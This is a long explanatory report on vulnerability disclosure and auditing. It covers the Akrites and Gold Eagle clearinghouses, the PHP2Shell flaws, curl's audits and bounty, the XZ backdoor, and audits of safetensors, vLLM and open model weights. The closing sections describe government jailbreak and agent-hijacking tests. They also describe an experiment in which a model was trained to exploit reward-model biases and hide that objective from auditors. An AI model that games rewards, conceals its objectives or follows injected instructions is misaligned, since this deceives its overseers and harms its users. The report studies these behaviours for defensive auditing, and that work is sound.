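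If the library has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and provide a fix for the latest version. Users of older versions may have to upgrade first.

### Objections from open-source developers

This last role caused alarm on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. One message repeated a rumour that Akrites would declare itself the maintainer of any project that didn't fix its software "fast enough". David Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied by quoting the announcement to show that the role applies only to packages that nobody is actively maintaining.

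He is right about the announcement, but it doesn't define "active", so a volunteer who answers email once a month might or might not count. Akrites could reassure maintainers by publishing how long it will wait for an answer and how a maintainer who returns can take the project back.

Another subscriber, Albert Veli, worried that Akrites would duplicate the distros list and fragment the community. Alan Coopersmith replied that the distros list handles only the final stage, after a project has fixed a flaw. Perron agreed and said Akrites was looking into how to work with the list.

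That largely resolves the worry about overlap, but it doesn't settle who learns about flaws early. Distributions get advance notice so they can pass a fix on to all their users, but Akrites' members include Citi and JPMorganChase, which mainly use the software themselves. If a bank's engineer handled a report, the bank could protect its own systems before its competitors heard of the flaw. Neither the announcement nor the open letter explains whether engineers on loan may tell their employers what they see. Akrites also promises to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers strike, which might require telling some of them early.

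Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, questioned the emphasis on secrecy. He argued that a flaw isn't really secret if language models can discover it, and that an embargo might only delay the fix.

Akrites' estimate of duplicate reports offers a rough test of Corbet's argument. If 30 of every 100 reports are duplicates, the 100 reports describe 70 different flaws. At most 30 of those flaws can have more than one report, so at least 40, or 57%, have only one. The argument is strong for a flaw that five companies find in the same week, because an attacker with a similar model would probably find it too. It is weaker for a flaw with only one report, although an attacker could have found that flaw without reporting it. The response team could therefore shorten the embargo whenever a second report of the same flaw arrives.

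### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle's legal basis is President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" and required it to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and help to distribute patches.

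The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, and said it had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with their existing powers and resources.

| | Akrites | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Linux Foundation | US Treasury, CISA and Department of War |
| Resources | Members' fees and engineers, seed money from Alpha-Omega | Existing government resources |
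| Software | Critical open-source packages | Open-source and commercial software in critical infrastructure |
| Role in fixing flaws | Prepares patches with maintainers | Ranks flaws and coordinates patching |

Gold Eagle uses AI to check the reports it receives and remove duplicates. It then sends selected reports to VINCE, a disclosure platform run by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since 1988, so this part of the system is well tested. Akrites is also building its platform on VINCE. CISA planned to launch its own successor to VINCE, called VINCE-NT, on 17 September and to require it for all reports to the agency after 17 November, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*. A researcher who finds a flaw may now have to choose among several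 bodies that use similar software.

The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, information that Akrites can't easily supply. It could use that knowledge to tell maintainers which flaws to fix first and operators which patches to install. Experts quoted in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) saw the most value in this role.

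They were more doubtful about the rest. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, said that CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Corridor, wanted the administration to restore CISA's lost staff instead of creating something new. DiMolfetta (2026) has since reported, in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, that Lindsey Cerkovnik, the agency's head of vulnerability response, was also leaving.

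Moussouris also argues, in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, that the clearinghouse can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants, and that it cannot set one order for installing patches that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She advises recording how quickly people fix flaws now, because otherwise nobody will know whether Gold Eagle helped. Gold Eagle's early claims about speed did not include figures on this.

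Taking part is voluntary. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, has joined, according to its notice on the launch, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. Companies that share flaws want protection from lawsuits and public-records requests. A 2015 law offers this protection under certain conditions, but when Gold Eagle started, the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform would qualify for the protection.

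### Could the government use the flaws itself?

The Akrites letter calls an undisclosed flaw in widely used software "in effect, a weapon". The NSA, which the Treasury had to consult about Gold Eagle, defends American systems but also breaks into foreign ones. Nothing in the executive order stops an agency from exploiting a submitted flaw. The Department of War sponsors the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. The institute must remain independent, but K&L Gates notes that the institute must also fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor.

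Government agencies use general rules called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for use against adversaries, and the National Security Council oversees the process, according to Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. The order creating Gold Eagle doesn't mention this process and leaves unclear how it applies to flaws that companies submit.

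An agency could exploit a submitted flaw before it is fixed. If a fix takes three months, an agency that learned of the flaw on the first day could use it throughout that time. This is a more realistic worry than an agency keeping the flaw to itself for years, because the finder also knows about it and can tell the maintainers. Gold Eagle passes on only some of its reports, and outsiders can't tell whether a report went no further because an analyst thought the flaw minor, nobody had time to read the report, or an agency wanted to keep the flaw to itself. There is no public evidence that any agency has exploited a flaw submitted to Gold Eagle.

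When flaws become easier to find, a government has less reason to keep any of them secret. Suppose the chance that a rival finds a particular flaw rises from 1% to 5% a month. The chance that the rival finds it within a year then rises from 11% to 46%, and the government's own citizens remain exposed while the flaw is kept secret. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the surge in discoveries requires changes to the government's process for keeping flaws secret.

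A useful rule would require Gold Eagle to tell maintainers about every confirmed flaw within a week and to publish how often it missed that deadline. Until such a rule exists, finders can guard against delays by reporting to Gold Eagle and the maintainers at the same time, though this brings back some of the duplicate reports. Neither measure would prevent theft. Moussouris calls a central store of unfixed flaws a "bug jackpot", and her warning applies to Akrites as well.

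### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

Finders can also decide for themselves whom to tell. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency also wanted any further work to stay within a small team that coordinated with it.

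The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. It announced no pause. In the companies' view, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

Ordinary coordinated disclosure may not work for a weakness in an encryption method. The maintainer of a single library can fix a flaw in it, but a weakness in an encryption method could affect thousands of programs, and telling all their maintainers would be almost the same as publishing it. Replacing the method could also take years. These are good reasons to tell few people at first.

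But the NSA has an interest in both breaking and protecting encryption, and the public has only the companies' word that there is no immediate danger. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies could let independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and publish their judgement of the danger. They could also publish hashes of the findings now, as Anthropic does for software flaws.

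## PHP and curl: what paid audits found and what they missed

In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws a day early because word of them had leaked. Two years earlier, a paid audit had pointed one of PHP's developers toward one of them. The data-transfer tool curl has also had paid audits, along with a bug bounty and searches with AI tools. For both projects, later searches of the same code give some idea of what the auditors missed.

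### The audit of PHP

The Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the PHP audit, OSTIF managed it, and Quarkslab carried it out over two months in 2024. The budget didn't cover the whole interpreter (the program that runs PHP code), according to *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) from the PHP Foundation, which employs some of PHP's developers.

*PHP-SRC audit* (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of the code that PHP's developers and OSTIF agreed mattered most. They included PHP-FPM, which manages the processes that answer visitors' requests on busy sites, and the code for file uploads, database connections, passwords and encryption. The assessment took 57 days. The auditors fuzzed part of PHP-FPM but ran out of time to fuzz the two database components.

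The auditors reported 27 findings, 17 of which affected security. Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues (2025) list two of high severity, six medium, nine low and ten informational. The foundation counts three high and five medium. The full report contains both counts, probably because somebody regraded a finding and didn't correct the text. One of the high-severity flaws let a malicious database server read fragments of memory left over from other queries.

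The auditors and the maintainers also disagreed about what counted as a vulnerability. Quarkslab gave a medium severity rating to a memory leak that a malicious programmer could use to exhaust a shared server's memory. PHP's maintainers didn't treat it as a security issue, because their policy is to trust the people who write a site's code.

In April 2025 the foundation announced that PHP's developers had "addressed all identified issues", and OSTIF also called the findings resolved. But the published report, last revised four weeks earlier, leaves out the details of one high and one medium finding because the fixes were "complex and in progress". A copy of the announcement saved by a Luxembourg security centre, *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (Pronskiy, 2025), describes the withheld high-severity finding as a memory flaw in PHP's filters. The foundation's current version omits that line.

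### Two years without a fix

The two flaws that PHP fixed on 21 October 2026, known together as PHP2Shell, were in its memory management and error handling. The first involved the limit PHP sets on the memory each request can use. If a request hit that limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave internal data half-built and later treat it as complete. In the second, a serious error could leave a process referring to memory that had belonged to an earlier request. Either flaw could let an attacker without a password run code on the server.

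Both flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026). Calif, the security firm that reported the first flaw, traces the history of such bugs back to 2004 in *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*. That year, the researcher Stefan Esser found an earlier way to attack PHP through its memory limit.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the first flaw stayed open so long. In 2024, a developer fixing one of Quarkslab's findings noticed signs of a wider problem. Someone suggested how an attacker might exploit it, but nobody found a way that worked, and other bugs looked more urgent. The security team drafted several fixes. One would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to crash servers,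 and a third would have required changes to many third-party extensions. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and also blamed a shortage of developers who understood that part of PHP.

Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials "took no action" in 2024. That is too harsh, because they drafted several fixes, though the drafts did not make users safer.

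Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security company Wiz found another way to exploit it by 24 August. In its account, the foundation does not credit an earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos with finding either flaw. Calif's researchers also knew Esser's work well, so their success came partly from human knowledge of PHP as well as from the models.

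Because so many people had found the flaw within two weeks, there was good reason for a short embargo, but PHP's developers still had to make the decision they had postponed in 2024. They needed 71 days from Calif's report to the release, and some of them worked around the clock towards the end.

### The leak

The embargo broke on 20 October, two days before the planned release. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating at about 15:00 UTC that day, with an exaggerated severity score. Five hours later, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack and then deleted it, but copies had already spread. The security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the bugs were real, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). PHP moved the release forward by a day but couldn't release it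 sooner because distributors were still packaging the fix.

The foundation also accused Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, of publishing software that contained it before the release. Attackers could then study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard didn't answer Greig's questions.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers spread. If those attempts targeted the new flaws, either information about them had already leaked or an attacker had found them independently.

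Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that limited access to their sites. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive the fix. Cisco's researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

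Even so, the feared wave of attacks didn't come. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers. Irei asks whether the security world overreacted. The lack of mass attacks can't settle that, since people rushed to patch or disconnect their servers to prevent them. But if as many servers remained unpatched as Cisco's researchers feared, the flaws were probably also harder to exploit reliably than first reported.

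A month later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a related flaw that could again let an attacker run code if PHP was interrupted while overwriting a visitor's stored session.

### Was the flawed code in scope?

The list of parts that Quarkslab agreed to examine doesn't include memory management or error handling. Quarkslab's threat model also focused on PHP-FPM, whereas the most complete attack worked against servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server. The flawed code therefore seems to have been outside the audit's scope.

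However, the public documents don't fully settle the question. Every component on the list relies on PHP's memory management, and the threat model included attackers who use a memory error to take control of a server. The first flaw also affected PHP-FPM when a website's own code made an attack possible. The scope allowed for extra tasks that the report doesn't name, and the foundation doesn't identify the finding that led its developer to the problem. The withheld memory flaw is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess.

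The auditors came close to finding the first of the two flaws in one test. To demonstrate the memory leak, they ran PHP into its memory limit, and they noted that the script stopped early and left a stray file behind. Their write-up doesn't discuss whether the sudden stop had damaged PHP's internal data, which was the danger in that flaw.

Even a perfect audit wouldn't have helped users if the maintainers couldn't agree on a fix. A funder could have paid for an engineer to work on the difficult findings and asked a year later why two of them were still secret. Quarkslab returned to PHP in 2025 to check examples in the documentation, but its list of audits for OSTIF includes no second audit of the interpreter. The PHP security team has since begun moving to majority decisions, which cost nothing and might have ended the delay sooner.

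### Four ways of searching curl

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it, writes openly about how people find its flaws. Mozilla's audit fund paid the German firm Cure53 to examine curl in 2016. Trail of Bits did the second audit in 2022, and Stenberg described it as several hundred hours of expert scrutiny. The project also ran a bug bounty, starting in 2019. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg a long list of possible bugs found with AI-assisted tools.

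| Search | Results | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cure53's audit, 2016 | 23 issues, 9 of them vulnerabilities | 20 days of testing |
| Trail of Bits' audit, 2022 | 14 issues, 2 of which became CVEs | Several hundred hours |
| Bug bounty, April 2019 to January 2026 | 87 confirmed vulnerabilities | Over $100,000 in rewards |
| Rogers's AI-assisted search, 2025 | About 50 bug fixes within weeks, mostly minor | No payment from curl |

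The bounty paid about $1,150 per vulnerability, close to what the European Commission's bounties cost. If the 2022 audit had cost $67,000, the average for OSTIF's audits in 2024, each of its two CVEs would have cost $33,500. This comparison makes the bounty look better than it should, because it leaves out the unpaid time of hunters who found nothing and of the maintainers who read their reports. It also leaves out the auditors' threat model and fuzzers.

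The bounty did turn up a serious flaw that the 2022 auditors hadn't reported. In early 2020, Stenberg rewrote the code that connects curl to one kind of proxy, a server that relays traffic. He made a mistake that let an overlong address overflow the program's memory. The flaw was there throughout Trail of Bits' audit and remained until October 2023. Jay Satiro, who had contributed to curl for years, reported it and received $4,660, then the largest reward curl had paid.

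### Why Stenberg stopped paying

In January 2026 Stenberg announced that the bounty would end. For years, more than 15% of reports had described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, partly because people submitted plausible nonsense written by AI. He also complained of poor reports from humans, and of reporters who cared more about a reward than about improving curl.

Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of the security team for at least half an hour. If three people spend half an hour each, a false report takes 1.5 person-hours. The team then wastes about 8.5 person-hours on false reports for every real vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and 28.5 when 5% are.

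AI also made bad reports worth sending. If a careless report has a 1% chance of earning a $1,000 reward, it is worth $10 on average to its sender. That is poor pay if the report takes a day to write, but good pay if a chatbot can produce it in a minute.

Rogers used AI too, and Stenberg called the findings "truly awesome" after fixing the first 22 bugs. The tools flagged places where the code didn't do what a comment said it did, or where curl departed from a protocol's official specification. Ordinary scanners rarely catch such mistakes, because doing so requires understanding what the code is for.

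Stenberg's two reactions are consistent. He objected to unchecked reports and to a reward that encouraged people to send them, not to the technology. The same model can produce a useful or a useless report, depending on how much work its user does afterwards. But ending the rewards may lead skilled outsiders to work on software that pays for reports, and it can't prevent a flood of valid ones. Later in 2026, curl temporarily paused all its security work.

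### A back door after the audit

Flaws like those in PHP and curl are mistakes that stay in the code until somebody notices them, but the back door in XZ, a compression tool built into most Linux systems, was deliberate. Its author spent more than two years preparing it.

Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to XZ in 2021. The tool's only maintainer was overworked, and other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person, pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a back door that would have let the attacker take control of some Linux systems through the remote-login service.

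The attacker hid most of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The instruction that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public source repository, where an auditor would normally read the code. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the back door in late March because logging in to his test machine took about half a second too long.

Auditors in 2022 would have found ordinary code, much of it written by a helpful newcomer. Even on the day of the release, they might have missed the back door if they had read only the repository. They would have had a better chance if the audit had also covered how the project builds its releases and who can publish them. TrueCrypt's users had a similar worry about their Windows download.

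Paying a second maintainer might have protected XZ better than an audit, because Jia Tan gained control largely by offering help that nobody else was giving.

### Does money buy security?

In 2024, the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, looked for a wider connection between funding and security. Its researchers recorded which of the 1,000 most downloaded Python and JavaScript packages had sources of funding, such as donation platforms, and compared this with the packages' results on OpenSSF's Scorecard. Packages with funding tended to have better security practices, which is the moderate correlation that Osborne and colleagues cite.

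The correlation doesn't show that the money caused the better practices. A well-organised team is more likely both to set up a donation page and to switch on automatic tests. Popular packages attract donors, as well as contributors who tidy up the code. Scorecard also gives credit for contributors from several organisations, so a project with corporate support can score higher without any change to its code.

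Scorecard also measures practices, and a project with good practices can still have dangerous flaws. PHP had a foundation, paid developers and a recent audit when Calif found a way to take over its servers. The study is useful evidence that money and good practices go together, but it provides little evidence about audits, because projects can spend donations on anything.

For a better test, a funder could list suitable projects, audit a randomly chosen half, and promise the rest an audit two years later. Before those later audits began, a separate team would search every project with the same tools and for the same length of time, without knowing which ones had been audited. It would count the serious flaws that dated from before the trial. AI models make such a uniform search far cheaper than it was a few years ago.

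The team would also record whether maintainers had fixed what the auditors reported, since PHP's trouble began after the audit. It would also have to track scans by AI companies, which might find the same flaws in both groups and hide the effect of the audits.

Suppose the final search finds serious old flaws in 40% of the projects still waiting for an audit and in 20% of those already audited. The trial would need about 80 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. The first 80 audits would cost about $5.4 million at OSTIF's average price for 2024, or twice its income in 2025. Funders who meant to audit all 160 projects anyway would pay little extra beyond the final search, but half the projects would have to wait.

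## Auditing an open AI model: its software and its weights

An open-weight AI model comes as ordinary software and a file of learned numbers, called weights. Auditors can read the software line by line, as Quarkslab's engineers read parts of PHP. The weights are also public, often hundreds of billions of them, but nobody can read them the way an auditor reads code.

| Part | What it does | Public? | Can an auditor read it? |
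|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Loads the model and answers requests | Usually | Yes, like any program |
| File format | Determines how the weights are stored | Usually | Yes |
| Weights | Determine the model's answers | Yes | Only as numbers |
| Training data | Supplies the text the model learns from | Seldom | Yes, but there is far too much of it |
| Training code | Turns the data into weights | Sometimes | Yes |

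A few developers publish their training data and code along with the weights, as the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has done for its OLMo models. Outsiders can search that data for anything suspicious, but they would have to retrain the model to confirm that the weights came from it. Retraining is expensive, and small differences in hardware or timing usually change the resulting weights. TrueCrypt's users had a similar doubt about whether the Windows download matched the source code, but they could at least compile the program on a home computer.

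### The safetensors audit

For years, people mostly shared weights in files made with pickle, a tool that comes with the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Its maker can add instructions that run any code on the computer that opens it, so loading a stranger's model was as risky as running a stranger's program.

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, developed the safetensors format as a replacement. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header. The header lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, and the blocks follow. A program that opens the file reads numbers from it and does not run any of its contents as instructions.

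In 2023, Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI ordered an audit of safetensors, which all three wanted to make their default format (EleutherAI, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*). Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues at Trail of Bits reported the results on 3 May in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (2023). Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) puts the effort at two weeks.

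The auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but the written description of the format was imprecise in places and the library accepted some files it should have rejected. Someone could have used this to make a polyglot, a file that different programs accept as different file types. A security scanner might read the file as harmless weights while another program reads it as something malicious. The developers corrected the description, added many of the tests the auditors proposed, and made the library reject files with gaps or leftover bytes that the header doesn't account for.

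Safetensors was nearly ideal to audit because the library is small, with a written specification and one clear guarantee, that opening a file never runs code. It has since joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to SecurityBrief.

However, a model download often includes settings and program code as well as weights, and a safe format for the weights doesn't protect a user whose program runs that code. Hugging Face's diffusers library, which runs image-generating models, has a safeguard meant to stop it from running such code unless the user agrees. In July 2026 Zafran Security published three high-severity flaws that let a crafted download bypass the safeguard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

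### The vLLM audit

vLLM is the most widely used open-source program for serving language models. It has more than 5.6 million downloads a month and supports over 1,000 model designs, according to *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026). Derek Zimmer of OSTIF offered vLLM's maintainers a free review in a forum post, *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*. The industry fund Alpha-Omega paid for the audit, OSTIF managed it, and the German firm X41 D-Sec carried it out. Alpha-Omega announced the results on 13 October 2026.

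The audit's most far-reaching finding was in code that vLLM's maintainers don't control. vLLM depends on Starlette, a Python library for building web services. Every web request includes the name of a site and the page requested. Starlette combined the two to rebuild the full address without checking that the site name was well formed. If a program used that address to control access, a malformed name could make it check permissions for one page while Starlette served another. An outsider could then reach pages meant only for administrators.

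OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) credits a senior expert at X41 with finding the flaw through manual analysis. The flaw affected a large share of the Python software for running language models. Some of these programs can load new models or run tools on request, so an intruder might then have taken over the server.

vLLM's own check for access keys relied on the rebuilt address, so people without a key could use the model. A notice from CERT.UG, Uganda's computer emergency response team, gives this related flaw a severity of 9.1 out of 10. It was in every version from 0.3.0 until the maintainers fixed it in version 0.22.0.

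The fix for Starlette took nearly four months. HackingPassion, a security blog, gives these dates for 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | X41 finds the flaw during the vLLM audit |
| 4 February | X41 contacts Starlette's maintainer |
| 1 March | The maintainer proposes a patch |
| 21 May | The maintainer releases the patch |
| 22 May | The flaw becomes public |

Operators of affected servers therefore had one day to install the patch before the flaw became public. OSTIF later published more details because many operators still hadn't updated. It also thought the severity rating in Starlette's notice badly understated the danger. Both ratings may be defensible, since Starlette only rebuilt an address wrongly and the serious harm arose in programs that relied on that address. But users who saw only Starlette's notice might well have put off the update.

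OSTIF defended the maintainer, who was dealing with many other security reports at the time and who, it wrote, "owed us nothing". Without a fix in Starlette, thousands of projects would each have had to protect themselves. Because the auditors traced the problem beyond vLLM's own code to its source, the audit helped many other projects as well as vLLM.

Most flaws in serving software would look familiar to curl's auditors. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes a calculation in vLLM that could exceed the largest number it had room for, so one user received part of another user's answer. It also describes a flaw in code that the maintainers had missed when they patched three flaws of the same kind. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that in August 2026 researchers presented ten vulnerabilities, including critical memory errors, in llama.cpp, another program for running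 open models.

Serving software differs from an old library like zlib mainly in how fast it changes. According to Luu, vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. At that rate, they would have merged about 16,500 changes between X41's discovery of the Starlette flaw and the announcement of the audit's results. Most of the changes were probably harmless, but the case for re-auditing vLLM is much stronger than for a library that changes twice a week.

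### Why nobody can read the weights

When Trail of Bits found that an ordinary member of an organisation on PyPI could invite a new owner, its engineers could point to the place in the code where a check was missing. Auditors can't point to a flaw in a model's weights in the same way. The weights are numbers that a training program, rather than a developer, adjusts a little at a time until the model's output resembles the training data or earns high scores. A behaviour such as refusing to help with a crime may depend on millions of these numbers, each of which also affects many other behaviours.

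Auditors of weights also lack a specification. Joshua Rogers's tools found bugs in curl partly by comparing the code with the official description of a protocol. Developers of AI models publish general descriptions of how their models should behave, but these can't specify the right answer to every question. If a Chinese model refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, its developer may consider the refusal correct and a user in Taiwan may consider it a defect.

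Testing has limits too, because a model's behaviour depends on the prompt. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible prompts of just ten tokens, and real prompts can run to many thousands. Models also usually generate text partly at random. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a tester would need to send it about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. Fuzzing has a similar problem, but a fuzzer can detect a crash, whereas a person, or another model trained for the task, has to judge whether a model's answer is bad.

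People who examine weights have mostly used two methods. In an evaluation, testers give the model tasks and measure how well or how safely it performs. In an auditing experiment, one group of researchers plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another tries to find it.

### Government evaluations

The best-known official evaluations of open-weight models come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish the results. In response, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks in September 2025, and the American models did better on most.

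The largest differences concerned security. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models.

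CAISI has since evaluated models from two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which makes GLM.

| Model | Date of evaluation | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind American models on most benchmarks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier |
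| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 |

CAISI (2026) estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag by combining benchmarks from five fields into a single scale, on which a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task 20% of the time (odds of one to four), a model 200 points ahead has odds of three to four and solves it about 43% of the time.

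The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with CAISI on the preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on a software flaw, Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to CAISI. The agencies also tested it on a simulated attack against a company network, which has many steps that get harder later on. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reports. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it initial access.

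AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this newer Moonshot model, whose weights became public in November, performed about as well as Anthropic's model from June on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. In July, AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

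#### Whose interest, and whose method

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American industry, and the AI Action Plan directed it to examine Chinese models. Its DeepSeek evaluation measured how often models repeated misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party, but not how often they repeated misleading claims that favor the US government. An article in Just Security urges the US government to write testing standards with American developers, and predicts that no Chinese model "would come close" to passing. If a country's companies help write a test that is expected to exclude their competitors, foreign users have reason to doubt the results.

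Some of CAISI's published results favor Chinese models. It called GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out, and found it potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. AISI, which belongs to a different government, took part in the Kimi K3 assessment. And because the weights are public, a laboratory in Paris or Beijing can test exactly the same model, which it can't do with a closed model that the developer may change at any time.

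An evaluation shows only what the testers got a model to do. Some models need more computing time or different software to perform their best, so a fixed budget can make them look weaker than they are. A result such as "step 17" is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of what the model could do for a patient attacker. Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the tasks tested. CAISI's estimate of eight months covered five fields, while AISI's estimate of four to seven months covered only cyberattacks, so the two don't conflict.

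The jailbreak scores are the hardest to interpret. In its full assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well. Jailbreak scores matter more to a company that offers the model through a public chatbot and wants it to refuse harmful requests from strangers. Hijacking scores matter to almost everyone who uses the model as an agent, because the user is the victim of a hijacking and wants the defence to work.

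These evaluations measure known abilities and weaknesses, and are not audits in the sense used for software. A model could score very well and still have a secret behaviour that none of the tasks triggered.

### Searching for a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a language model's hidden objective (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). The experiment, run at Anthropic, concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A language model trained this way may learn to give answers that score well but serve the user badly.

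The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on documents they had written about these biases, then trained it to exploit many of the biases, and finally trained it not to admit what it was doing. The model also exploited biases it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than separate habits.

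Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would, and did not identify it.

The successful teams provoked the model with unusual prompts and searched the training data, where they could find the documents about biases. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. A team that found a pattern connected with reward models could use it to work out what to look for in the data.

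No team in the experiment had the weights but not the training data. That case matters most for open-weight models, because an outsider who downloads Kimi or GLM is in that position. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the three teams' success came from the weights and how much from the data. With only four teams, luck or skill could also partly explain the difference between success and failure.

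Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent investigated the same model and identified the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. An auditor can make many attempts if each costs little, but still has to identify the correct explanation among many plausible ones.

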